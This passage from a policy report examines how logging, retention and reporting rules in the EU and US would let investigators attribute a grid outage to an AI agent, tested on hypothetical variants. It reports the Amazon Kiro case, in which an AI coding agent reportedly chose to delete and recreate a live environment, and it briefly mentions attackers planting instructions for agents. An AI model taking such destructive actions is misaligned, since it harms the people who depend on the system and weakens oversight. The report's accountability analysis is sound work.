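A loss of supply without physical damage is especially hard to classify. The hypothetical outage cut off 40,000 customers but left the network intact. A long power cut can endanger people who use medical equipment at home, but a provider could argue that this harm is too indirect to count. The Commission used similar reasoning to exclude imbalance forecasts, even though it accepted that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability.

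An amending law may make exclusion harder. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted seven weeks after the draft guidelines appeared, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience. But it counts any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, so a vendor could not avoid the logging duties by calling its agent an optimiser if a wrong command could hurt somebody. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

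Requiring an operator to approve each step would not change the classification. Dividing the work among sub-agents would not change it either, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

The rules would not help much with an intruder's agent, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not intend it as a safety component.

### The new dates and an exemption for older systems

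The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the logging duties for infrastructure systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws.

Systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, including copies sold later. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its voltage agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the logging requirements.

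The Omnibus does not explain when an update to an agent's language model becomes a significant change in design. A vendor might argue that it has only replaced a component, although the agent could issue different commands with the new model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. That deadline could matter for water supply, which municipalities run in much of Europe, though whether a municipal company counts as a public authority may depend on its legal form.

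The Omnibus also strengthens the position of companies that build agents on another supplier's model. The model's supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The law now allows fines for breaching this duty. A company building a voltage agent could use the agreement to obtain the exact model version behind each decision.

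### Unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into detailed requirements. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and links it to the AI Act.

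Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment, so neither was final. The German standards body DIN already lists ISO/IEC 24970 with the year 2026 in its title, which suggests that it has been published or soon will be.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, and storing and protecting logs. It could fill some of the gaps in Article 12. But it applies to every sector, so a utility would probably still have to specify the fields that link an agent's log to a breaker and a SCADA entry. The draft's section on identifying the people who reviewed a result covers only biometric systems.

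Such standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has more specific logging duties. It covers machines with moving parts, such as pumps, but excludes high-voltage switchgear, so it would not cover breaker 12.

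Under Annex III of the regulation, a machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. It must also be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. A tracing log must record data about interventions and about each version of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.

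An additional rule applies to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. This rule comes unusually close to requiring decision provenance. But "self-evolving" is ambiguous, and a manufacturer might argue that it excludes a neural network whose weights no longer change.

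These records would help if an agent had rewritten a pump's safety software, but much less if an agent in the control room had ordered the pump to stop, because that agent would not be part of the machine's safety system. The regulation also limits the use of both kinds of log to proving that the machine complies with the law when a national authority asks, so the utility's own investigators would need a contract with the manufacturer to be sure of getting the logs.

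The Omnibus leaves these clauses and the January date unchanged, but under it the AI Act's logging articles will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding duties, including log retention, to the Machinery Regulation, and these duties must apply by 2 August 2028.

### IEC 62443 and non-repudiation

IEC 62443 is the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Part 3-3, published in 2013, lists the security functions a control system should have at each of four levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills.

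| Function | Lowest level that requires it |
|---|---|
| Generate audit records in eight categories | 1 |
| Put a timestamp on audit records | 2 |
| Protect audit records from unauthorised access, change and deletion | 2 |
| Identify each program and device uniquely | 3 |
| Synchronise clocks within the system | 3 |
| Determine whether a particular person took an action | 3 |
| Determine whether a particular program or device took an action | 4 |
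| Write audit records to media that cannot be overwritten | 4 |

The standard's audit categories include access control, failed requests, control system events and configuration changes. An altered relay setting would fall under configuration changes, whereas NERC's CIP-010 baseline does not cover such settings. A breaker command could count as a control system event, but the standard does not expressly require a record of every command. Each audit record must identify its source, which may be a device, a program or a person's account.

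Non-repudiation means having enough evidence that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it. IEC 62443 requires it for human actions at level 3 but does not extend it to software until level 4. A level 3 system would need to be able to prove that `operator-114` approved the switching steps, but not that the voltage agent sent the command.

Even level 4 requires identification only down to the "software process", so two AI sub-agents running inside one program could share an identity. The standard does not require a record of the instructions or data behind an action, and it sets no fixed retention period. Part 3-3 requires only that the system be capable of the functions it specifies, so a utility could buy a level 4 product and leave some of them switched off.

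### Electricity, pipelines, water and nuclear plants

A separate EU cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity flows took effect in June 2024. It applies to companies whose failure could seriously affect those flows. Their systems must provide security logs so that staff can detect anomalies and collect information about attacks. These logs, like those under the NERC monitoring standard, might not include a normal command from an authorised agent. The code sets no fixed retention period for the logs.

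In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issues security directives to the owners of critical pipelines. The version in force in 2025 required them to continuously collect and analyse data for signs of intrusion and unusual behaviour, and to keep the data long enough to investigate cybersecurity incidents effectively. This flexible period could be better than a fixed 90 days, but an owner that has never considered that its own AI agent could make an error may choose a period too short to investigate one.

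US water utilities have the weakest federal duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to electronic systems, and to prepare emergency plans. It does not require them to record logins or commands. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' routine inspections, but withdrew the plan after a legal challenge. If an agent stopped a pump, investigators might have only the records the utility had chosen to keep.

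Nuclear plants have much stricter rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires them to protect digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness. Its guidance recommends audit records with timestamps, protection against tampering, and non-repudiation for individuals. Plants must keep the records needed to show compliance, which include log files under the guidance, until their licence ends, and must keep superseded versions for at least three years. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, so some details may change. In Europe, the AI Act's infrastructure category does not cover safety components in nuclear energy production.

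### Which rules come closest

| Rules | Scope | Events recorded | Minimum retention | Tamper protection for logs | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including safety components at critical entities | Events relevant to risk, substantial changes and monitoring | Six months | Not specified | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, but not high-voltage switchgear | Interventions, safety software versions, some safety decisions | Five years; one year for decisions | General protection of critical software and data | Self-evolving systems |
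| IEC 62443-3-3 | Industrial control systems; voluntary | Eight categories of security event | None fixed | From level 2 | No |
| EU electricity code | Companies important to cross-border flows | Security events | None fixed | Not specified | No |
| US pipeline directive (2025) | Critical pipelines | Data for detecting intrusions and anomalies | Long enough to investigate | Not specified | No |
| US nuclear rules and guidance | Safety, security and emergency systems | Access and security events | Until the licence ends; three years if superseded | Yes | No |
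| US water law | Systems serving more than 3,300 people | None | None | None | No |

Among the binding rules, the AI Act comes closest to meeting the needs of attribution because it requires the AI system to keep a general log. Its six-month minimum retention period would cover the 120 days before anyone asks about AI, and would just cover the earlier example of an altered relay setting, where the relevant entry was 180 days old. But a provider might comply with a log that omitted the approval or the age of a voltage reading, and the Act does not require the SCADA and relay records needed to prove effect.

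IEC 62443 at level 4 is stronger for tracing an action to its origin, because the control system must be able to show which program took the action. A utility could combine the two in its contracts now, without waiting until December 2027 or settling whether its agent is a safety component. It could require the vendor to log the agent's inputs, approvals and commands and keep those logs for at least a year, and it could buy a control system with the level 4 audit functions switched on.

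## How outages are reported and their causes classified

Logs and relay records can help attribute an outage only if someone collects them before they expire and asks whether an AI agent was involved. In the United States, the cause a utility first suspects largely determines which reports it files, who investigates and which records it must preserve.

### Which outages a utility must report

Utilities must file the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* (Form DOE-417) when a disturbance meets any of 27 criteria. They have one hour to report a cyberattack that interrupts operations or an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts lasting 15 minutes. They have six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour. A final report, including the cause where appropriate, is due within 72 hours.

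The hypothetical outage affected 40,000 customers, too few to meet the customer criterion. Those customers would have to use an average of 7.5 kilowatts each, about six times the average for an American home, to reach 300 megawatts. Another criterion covers the unexpected loss of three or more parts of the bulk system, but only two lines opened. The utility might not have to file the form unless somebody suspected an intruder.

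Two NERC standards impose their own reporting duties. EOP-004 covers major disturbances and applies to grid operators, owners of transmission lines and power plants, and distribution companies, according to CAISO, which runs most of California's grid. CIP-008 covers cyber incidents. A utility can satisfy either standard by ticking a box on DOE-417 that lets the Energy Department forward the form. For a cyber incident, the utility must also describe the functional impact, the attack vector and the level of intrusion. These three items do not include whether a person or an AI agent chose the steps.

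An outage too small for these reports may still lead to a technical review. Under another NERC standard, PRC-004, the owner of a relay that trips a line on the bulk system has up to 120 days to decide whether the relay operated correctly. In the hypothetical case, the second line's relay operated correctly, so the engineers could close that review without asking who opened the first line.

### No box for an AI agent

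The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* lists causes including physical attack, cyber event, equipment failure, weather, operator action, "other" and "unknown". The current version, approved until May 2027, has no category for AI or automated decisions. Its instructions define a cyber event as a disruption caused by unauthorised access, so a mistake by the utility's own AI agent falls outside that category. The utility could tick "operator action" if it regards the agent as the operator's tool, or tick "other" and explain the agent's role in a comment.

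The list of causes is public, but a utility can ask the department to keep the written narrative confidential. If utilities mention agents only in their narratives, nobody outside the government could count the outages in which agents played a part.

State forms for local outages have similar gaps. The Illinois General Assembly's list of interruption causes has separate codes for snakes and squirrels but none for AI agents. An agent's wrong command would probably be coded as "switching error", which the list classes as a personnel error.

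NERC uses a more detailed scheme for the events it analyses. Its *ERO Cause Code Assignment Process* (2020) gives each cause a code with up to three levels. In an example from Texas RE's *Reliability 201*, A2B6C04 means an equipment problem (A2), specifically a defective or failed part (B6) that had reached the end of its life (C04). The scheme has no code for AI. The table matches possible explanations of the 14:03:07 command with the nearest entries in both schemes, though the matches are a matter of judgement.

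| Explanation | DOE-417 cause | Nearest NERC code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted on a stale voltage reading | Other | A2B7C02: inadequate data quality |
| Operator's approval was out of date | Operator action | A3B3C04: review assumed that the process would not change |
| Vendor's update changed the agent's behaviour | Other | A4B5C04: risks of a change not adequately reviewed |
| Agent's software had a bug | Other | A2B6C07: software failure |
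| Intruder planted instructions for the agent | Cyber event | No close match, but there is a "Cyber Security" label |
| Records show what happened but not why | Unknown | AZB2: report stops at the failure or error |

The NERC codes could describe many of the weaknesses behind an agent's mistake, and analysts can assign several codes to one event. But searching the database for AI would find nothing, because the same codes apply to faulty sensors and careless reviews that involved no agent. NERC could add a code for AI without changing the rest of the scheme, because main category A8 is unused.

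Analysts can also attach labels to an event, such as "Diagnostic Tools Lost", which applies when log files or similar records are lost during troubleshooting, a restart or restoration, so that nobody can later determine the cause. This label would fit the small Polish heating plant, where staff deleted the controllers' logs by restoring factory settings.

NERC says analysts should assign cause codes last, and only those the evidence supports, because coding too early can bias an investigation. This is sensible, but if nobody looks for an AI agent's involvement, the codes will not show it. NERC's rules also allow only one root cause per event, although they accept that analysts may be unable to identify the root cause of a large event.

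Many outages never receive a cause code. Utilities take part in event analysis voluntarily, according to *What is Event Analysis?* by WECC, the regional body for the western grid. Its examples of qualifying events include the loss of three or more facilities from a common cause and the accidental isolation of part of the grid. Only the more significant events receive a root cause analysis and cause codes, according to *Event Analysis* by MRO, a regional body in the Midwest.

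### How the first label affects the evidence

A utility's ordinary retention periods still apply after an outage unless it classifies the outage as a cyber incident or attempt covered by CIP-008. The final DOE-417 report, if required, is due on day 3. The utility must keep disturbance recordings only until day 10 and login logs only until day 90. It can still correct the form on day 120, but it may have deleted the evidence for the correction by then.

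| First suspected cause | Federal report | Extra duty to preserve logs |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | DOE-417 within an hour if it interrupts operations; CIP-008 report if it meets NERC's definition | Yes, if it is reportable under CIP-008 |
| Equipment failure | DOE-417 only if the outage is large enough | None |
| Operator error | DOE-417 only if the outage is large enough | None |
| Mistake by the utility's own agent | DOE-417 only if the outage is large enough | None |

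NERC can order a utility to keep more, but it needs a reason to ask.

#### CIRCIA's two-year rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to strengthen data preservation after cyber incidents. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains that the rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would require covered organisations to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, report a ransom payment within 24 hours, and preserve data for two years. The data would include relevant log entries, network data and forensic records. The rule would cover electric utilities that must report under CIP-008 or file DOE-417, and water systems serving more than 3,300 people.

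Keeping logs for two years would allow ample time for an investigation that starts on day 120, but the duty to keep them would begin only when the organisation believes that an incident has happened. It would not recover logs already deleted on day 91. The proposed definition of a cyber incident also requires someone to have acted without lawful authority, so it would probably exclude a mistake by an authorised agent. It would more likely cover instructions planted by an attacker, if the utility found them.

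None of these duties applies yet. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting for the review to finish on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final rule may differ from the proposal. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie expected CISA's June public meetings to offer clues about its changes (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

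In November, CISA also introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports, with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. A 2026 draft of its questions, the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, also has a category for "Human (or technology) errors", such as system misconfiguration. That would be the closest match for an authorised agent's mistake, though it would not distinguish the agent from a person who mistyped a setting.

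Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one cyber incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A utility may therefore have to describe the same event in several ways.

### Laws on reporting AI incidents

Other laws attach the reporting duty to the AI system instead of the outage. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A vendor that replaced the voltage agent's model the day after an outage could breach this rule.

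A utility that only uses the agent also has duties, though lighter ones than the provider's. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the provider and then the authorities. A utility that built the agent itself has the provider's duties.

The Act covers a disruption only if it is "irreversible", so if the utility restored power to all 40,000 customers that evening, it could argue that no reporting duty arose. Serious harm to someone's health would count separately, even if the agent caused it only indirectly. The Act also narrows the duty for providers that already have equivalent reporting obligations under other EU law. The duty will probably not apply to infrastructure systems until December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply to them.

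The US state laws apply to companies that develop the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The hypothetical outage would have to cause over $25,000 of property damage per customer to reach the $1 billion threshold.

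New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for such reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. From 2028, it will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three laws requires a utility to report an outage merely because it used an agent. The laws also would not normally cover a company that built the voltage agent on another developer's model. They would cover the model's developer, but that developer might never hear about the outage. California lets members of the public submit reports, so a utility could submit one voluntarily.

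### Amazon, Kiro and the meaning of user error

Even when everybody knows an agent was involved in an outage, they may disagree about whether it was the cause. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool that customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The tool is a cloud service rather than OT, but the dispute that followed could easily arise in a control room.

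The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon had also told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

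These accounts are mostly compatible. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, so the access settings were a necessary condition. But Amazon's argument shows only that a person with the same permissions could have deleted it, not that a person would have. If a competent engineer would have repaired the system without deleting the environment, the agent's choice was also a necessary condition.

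Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. This does not show which account is right, because peer review would guard against errors by either people or agents. Better evidence would include the engineer's instructions to Kiro, the agent's action log and the result of giving other engineers or tools the same task, none of which Amazon has published. Both accounts also warrant some caution, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

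A utility in Amazon's position could tick both "operator action" and "other" on DOE-417. If NERC's analysts had to choose one root cause, they might reasonably choose the permissions, because those are easier to prove and fix, and the agent's part would appear only in the written account.

### The case for independent investigators

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the airline, determines the official cause of an airline accident. The NTSB is independent of the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. After an accident or one of certain serious incidents, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. This duty applies whatever the suspected cause, so an airline that blames its pilot must still keep the evidence about its software.

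The crash of Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 is a useful comparison. A faulty sensor caused the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The flight recorder stored automatic and manual commands to the aircraft's trim separately, so investigators could see that the pilots' commands opposed the software's. They published this evidence within a month. They did not have to classify the cause as either human error or automation, and their final report, a year after the crash, listed nine contributing factors, including the software's design, maintenance errors and the crew's response.

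An independent board for power and water outages could similarly demand records from a utility, an AI vendor and a cloud provider, none of which would control its conclusions. It could also develop expertise in AI agents that a single utility would seldom need. NERC has adopted part of the aviation approach by barring the use of its cause codes for compliance enforcement. But NERC also writes and enforces the reliability standards, so a utility may hesitate to volunteer an embarrassing log.

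There are good arguments against a new board. Outages are usually much less serious than airline crashes, and they are so much more common that the board could investigate only a small share of them. Aviation inquiries often take a year or more, but a utility has to decide within days whether to switch its agent back on. Detailed public reports could also help attackers. For the largest blackouts, governments can set up a special inquiry, as the United States and Canada did in 2003.

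The closest US precedent in cybersecurity was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022, partly on the NTSB model. The board could not compel companies to give evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a major breach of telephone networks.

Regulators could adopt aviation's preservation rule without creating an investigation board. After any outage above a set size, the utility would have to save its relay, SCADA and agent records immediately, and ask its vendors to do the same, before anyone had decided on a cause. The threshold would have to be lower than DOE-417's 50,000 customers to protect the evidence in the hypothetical case. The utility would bear some storage costs for outages that turned out to have ordinary causes, such as animal contact.

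## Would the evidence be enough? One outage tested under four sets of rules

A duty to preserve records after an outage helps only if the utility was already keeping useful records. Applying four sets of rules to the hypothetical outage shows how much investigators could prove under each.

| Rules | What the utility keeps |
|---|---|
| NERC today | The minimum under the standards now in force |
| NERC 2031 | The same, with CIP-007-7.1 and CIP-015-2 fully applied |
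| Guidance | NERC 2031, plus what the agencies recommended in 2025 and 2026: a separate identity for the agent and logs of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals |
| Full record | Guidance, plus decision provenance, tamper-evident storage, and at least a year's retention of agent, SCADA and relay records |

The test covers four variants of the outage:

- Agent alone: the voltage agent opens breaker 12 through the shared account, without an approved step.
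- Operator approved: the agent recommends opening the breaker, the operator accepts, and the command goes out under the operator's own account.
- Earlier setting: the agent lowered the pickup setting on the second line's relay 60 days before the outage. On the day, an operator opens breaker 12 for routine work.
- Intruder's agent: an outside agent logs in as `operator-114` and sends the command.

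The utility does exactly what each rule requires and deletes records as soon as the rule allows. The guidance sets no retention period, so the utility keeps records under it for 90 days, as it does with login logs. Nobody tampers with the records, and nobody suspects an intruder early enough to open an incident file.

A finding is established if two independent pieces of evidence agree and leave no plausible alternative. It is probable if the evidence favours one explanation without excluding the others. An operator's testimony counts as one piece of evidence. In the case of the intruder's agent, proof that someone other than the operator used the operator's account makes the origin only probable, because the intruder could have been a person.

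### If somebody asks within a week

| Variant | Rules | Origin | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | NERC today | Not established | Probable | Not established |
| Agent alone | NERC 2031 | Not established | Probable | Not established |
| Agent alone | Guidance | Established | Established | Probable |
| Agent alone | Full record | Established | Established | Probable |
| Operator approved | NERC today | Established | Probable | Not established |
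| Operator approved | NERC 2031 | Established | Probable | Not established |
| Operator approved | Guidance | Established | Established | Probable |
| Operator approved | Full record | Established | Established | Probable |
| Earlier setting | NERC today | Not established | Established | Not established |
| Earlier setting | NERC 2031 | Not established | Established | Not established |
| Earlier setting | Guidance | Established | Established | Probable |
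| Earlier setting | Full record | Established | Established | Probable |
| Intruder's agent | NERC today | Not established | Probable | Not established |
| Intruder's agent | NERC 2031 | Probable | Probable | Not established |
| Intruder's agent | Guidance | Probable | Probable | Not established |
| Intruder's agent | Full record | Probable | Established | Not established |

The future NERC standards improve only one of the 12 findings. If monitoring under CIP-015 flags the intruder's session as unusual, investigators have a reason to doubt that the operator sent the command. The monitoring does not help identify the utility's own agent, because its traffic is normal. In *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a talk for the regional body Texas RE, Georgoulis (2026) advises utilities to start broad and then narrow the data they collect to what is most relevant. That narrowing would probably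 exclude the agent's routine commands.

When FERC ordered the standard in 2023, one of its objectives was for utilities to keep network logs detailed enough "to draw meaningful conclusions" when investigating an incident. The final standard requires such detail only for traffic the utility judges anomalous.

The guidance makes the largest difference in the first week. When the agent acts alone, investigators can use its own log to identify it as the sender and compare the time of the command with the breaker's movement. Even with a full record, they can call the agent's reason for the command no more than probable, because rerunning a language model shows how often an input changes its decision but can't show whether it did so that afternoon.

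In the earlier-setting variant, the effect is the easiest part to prove. NERC's PRC-004 standard requires the utility to review the second line's trip. The engineers will have documented the low setting if they noticed it, and it will still be in the relay if they didn't. Either way, investigators can compare it with the setting on file and calculate whether the relay would have tripped at the old value. Finding out who changed the setting is much harder, because neither the software baseline nor the login rules cover a low impact relay's settings.

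With the intruder's agent, today's minimum could do harm, because the login log points to an innocent operator.

### What is left on day 120

| Record | Last day the utility must have it | On day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance recordings | Day 10, unless somebody requests them | Gone |
| Agent's log of the earlier relay change, under the guidance | Day 30 | Gone |
| Login logs from the day of the outage | Day 90 | Gone |
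| Operator's log and voice recordings | Day 90 | Gone |
| Agent's action log from that day, under the guidance | Day 90 | Gone |
| Events in the first relay's own memory | No set day; about day 100 in the earlier example | Probably overwritten |
| Review of the second line's trip | Beyond day 120 | Survives |
| List of people with access to `svc-control` | Three years, as compliance evidence | Survives |
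| Current relay settings | No set day | Survive unless somebody has changed them |

The paperwork that remains on day 120 could mislead investigators. It points to a person because the list of people with access to the shared account does not include the agent. If an operator approved the command, investigators can probably still identify the sender from the operator's memory.

| Variant | Rules | Origin | Effect | Reason |
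|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | NERC today, NERC 2031 or guidance | Not established | Probable | Not established |
| Agent alone | Full record | Established | Established | Probable |
| Operator approved | NERC today, NERC 2031 or guidance | Probable | Probable | Not established |
| Operator approved | Full record | Established | Established | Probable |
| Earlier setting | NERC today, NERC 2031 or guidance | Not established | Established | Not established |
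| Earlier setting | Full record | Established | Established | Probable |
| Intruder's agent | NERC today, NERC 2031 or guidance | Not established | Probable | Not established |
| Intruder's agent | Full record | Probable | Established | Not established |

A utility that followed all the guidance logged the right data but deleted it a month too soon, so by day 120 it can prove no more than a utility that met only today's NERC minimum.

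The evidence is stronger for the effect than for the origin or the reason because engineers investigate the effect straight away. They want to know within days why the second line tripped, and their report lasts longer than the recordings it is based on.

The retention period a utility needs is a simple sum. If a record is already a days old when the outage happens, and somebody first asks for it q days afterwards, the utility must keep it for at least:

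R = q + a

That gives 120 days for the 14:03:07 command and 180 days for the relay setting. Under the guidance with 90-day retention, investigators would have to request the logs for the setting within 30 days of the outage.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

An intruder may have entered the network long before the outage, so the utility may need logs from well before it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the intrusions investigated by Mandiant, a security company, in 2025 had gone undetected for a median of 14 days. For espionage, the median was 122 days, so in at least half of those cases a 90-day log would no longer have covered the break-in by the time it was discovered. Intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. If an intruder who had been in the network that long caused the outage, and the question came on day 120, the utility would need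 logs going back about 520 days, which is longer than a one-year rule would require.

Most of Mandiant's cases probably involve office networks. Detection is often quicker in industrial systems, but a few incidents take months to detect. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS Institute survey, found that organisations detected 49% of incidents within a day. About 9% took more than three months, and for another 13% the delay was unknown. Only about 70 of the 330 respondents had suffered an incident, so the 9% represents six or seven organisations.

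This year's survey suggests that detection has slowed. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that organisations caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours. According to Dragos, ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days in OT environments in 2025.

Credential theft, as in the intruder variant, is common. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the compromise of credentials shared between IT and OT as one of the two most frequent types of incident, at 31%.

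There seem to be no comparable figures for mistakes by a utility's own agent. The 120 days in the example is an assumption, but the table would be almost the same at day 91.

### Running the outage again without the command

To establish effect, investigators can apply the legal but-for test by determining whether the outage would have happened without the command. Engineers can do this with a power-flow calculation, which works out how much power each line carries for a given pattern of generation, demand and open breakers.

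They start from the state of the network just before 14:03:07, which control-centre software often saves. When one line opens, a fixed share of its power moves to a given neighbouring line. As an approximation:

new flow on second line = old flow on second line + d × old flow on first line

Here d is the share of the first line's power that shifts to the second line, and it depends on the layout of the network. Suppose the first line carried 120 megawatts, the second carried 90, and d is 0.9. After breaker 12 opens, the second line carries 90 + 0.9 × 120 = 198 megawatts. If its relay starts timing at the equivalent of 110 megawatts, the load is 1.8 times the pickup setting and the line trips after about nine seconds, as it did in the outage.

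This first run checks the model. If it had predicted 140 megawatts when the instruments recorded 198, nobody should trust its next result. The engineers then run the model again without the command. The second line stays at 90 megawatts, below its pickup setting, and does not trip, so the command was a but-for cause. This conclusion would hold even if d were only 0.5, because opening the breaker would still push the second line to 150 megawatts.

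The test still works when the command was one of several causes. Suppose an engineer had meant to enter a pickup setting of 210 megawatts but entered 110.

| Breaker 12 | Pickup setting | Power on second line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 110 MW | 198 MW | Trips |
| Left closed | 110 MW | 90 MW | Stays in service |
| Opened | 210 MW | 198 MW | Stays in service |
| Left closed | 210 MW | 90 MW | Stays in service |

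The line trips only when both the command and the wrong setting are present, so both are but-for causes. The calculation cannot divide the blame between them, because that depends on what the agent and the engineer should have known. In the earlier-setting variant, investigators would restore the old setting in the model instead of removing a command.

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outage. If a restoration script had been due to open the same breaker one second later, the outage would have happened even without the agent's command. The test would therefore not identify that command as a cause, even though it opened the breaker. Investigators can instead test whether the outage would have happened without either command, then report that the agent's command started the outage and that the script would otherwise have done so.

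Rising demand creates a similar problem. The engineers should continue the rerun through the rest of the day using the actual demand. If the second line would have overloaded at 17:40 anyway, the agent may have brought the outage forward by three and a half hours rather than caused an avoidable one.

A power-flow calculation describes the network after it has settled, not in the first moments after a switch opens. The calculation is adequate for a nine-second overload, but a collapse within a second or two needs a dynamic simulation, which requires more data and gives results that are easier to dispute. All of these tests need the saved network state, which, in the full record, the utility keeps with the SCADA data.

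### How far practice falls short

The tables assume that utilities follow the rules and that their equipment works. Surveys of industrial sites suggest that many have much weaker records than the tables assume, but these surveys mostly measure monitoring and detection, which are only a rough guide to whether investigators would find usable logs.

Muncaster reports that in the 2026 SANS survey, still only 13% of organisations could see activity at every stage of an attack. In Christopher's 2025 breakdown by Purdue level, only 20% reported full detection coverage at level 3 and 10% at level 2, where the SCADA server sits. No more than 13% had fully implemented session recording for remote access, which could show investigators what an intruder did under the operator's name.

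Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Dragos also found adequate monitoring at 46% of the sites it assessed, but that figure is uncertain because the company's *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* reports substantial deficiencies in 46% of architecture reviews. One of these findings may be the other stated backwards. Either way, roughly half the sites had inadequate monitoring.

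The company's casework is more relevant. In 2025, 30% of its incident investigations began with an operational problem that the owner could not explain, and in many of those cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell if an attacker was involved. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) also reports that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should lead to a cyber investigation. An organisation without such criteria could easily take 120 days to ask whether an AI agent was involved.

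North American utilities with high or medium impact systems probably do better than these averages, because auditors check their login logs. But no NERC standard requires an agent's action log, so an auditor has no reason to check it.

### The requirement that changes most

The next table counts how many of the 12 findings on day 120 would improve if a regulator added one requirement.

| Starting point | Added requirement | Findings that improve |
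|---|---|---|
| NERC today | CIP-007-7.1 and CIP-015-2 | 0 |
| NERC today | Keep existing records for a year | 1 |
| NERC today | Agent's action log under its own identity, kept for 90 days | 0 |
| NERC today | The same action log, kept for a year | 6 |
| Guidance | Decision provenance, kept for 90 days | 0 |
| Guidance | Tamper-evident storage | 0 |
| Guidance | Keep all records for a year | 9 |

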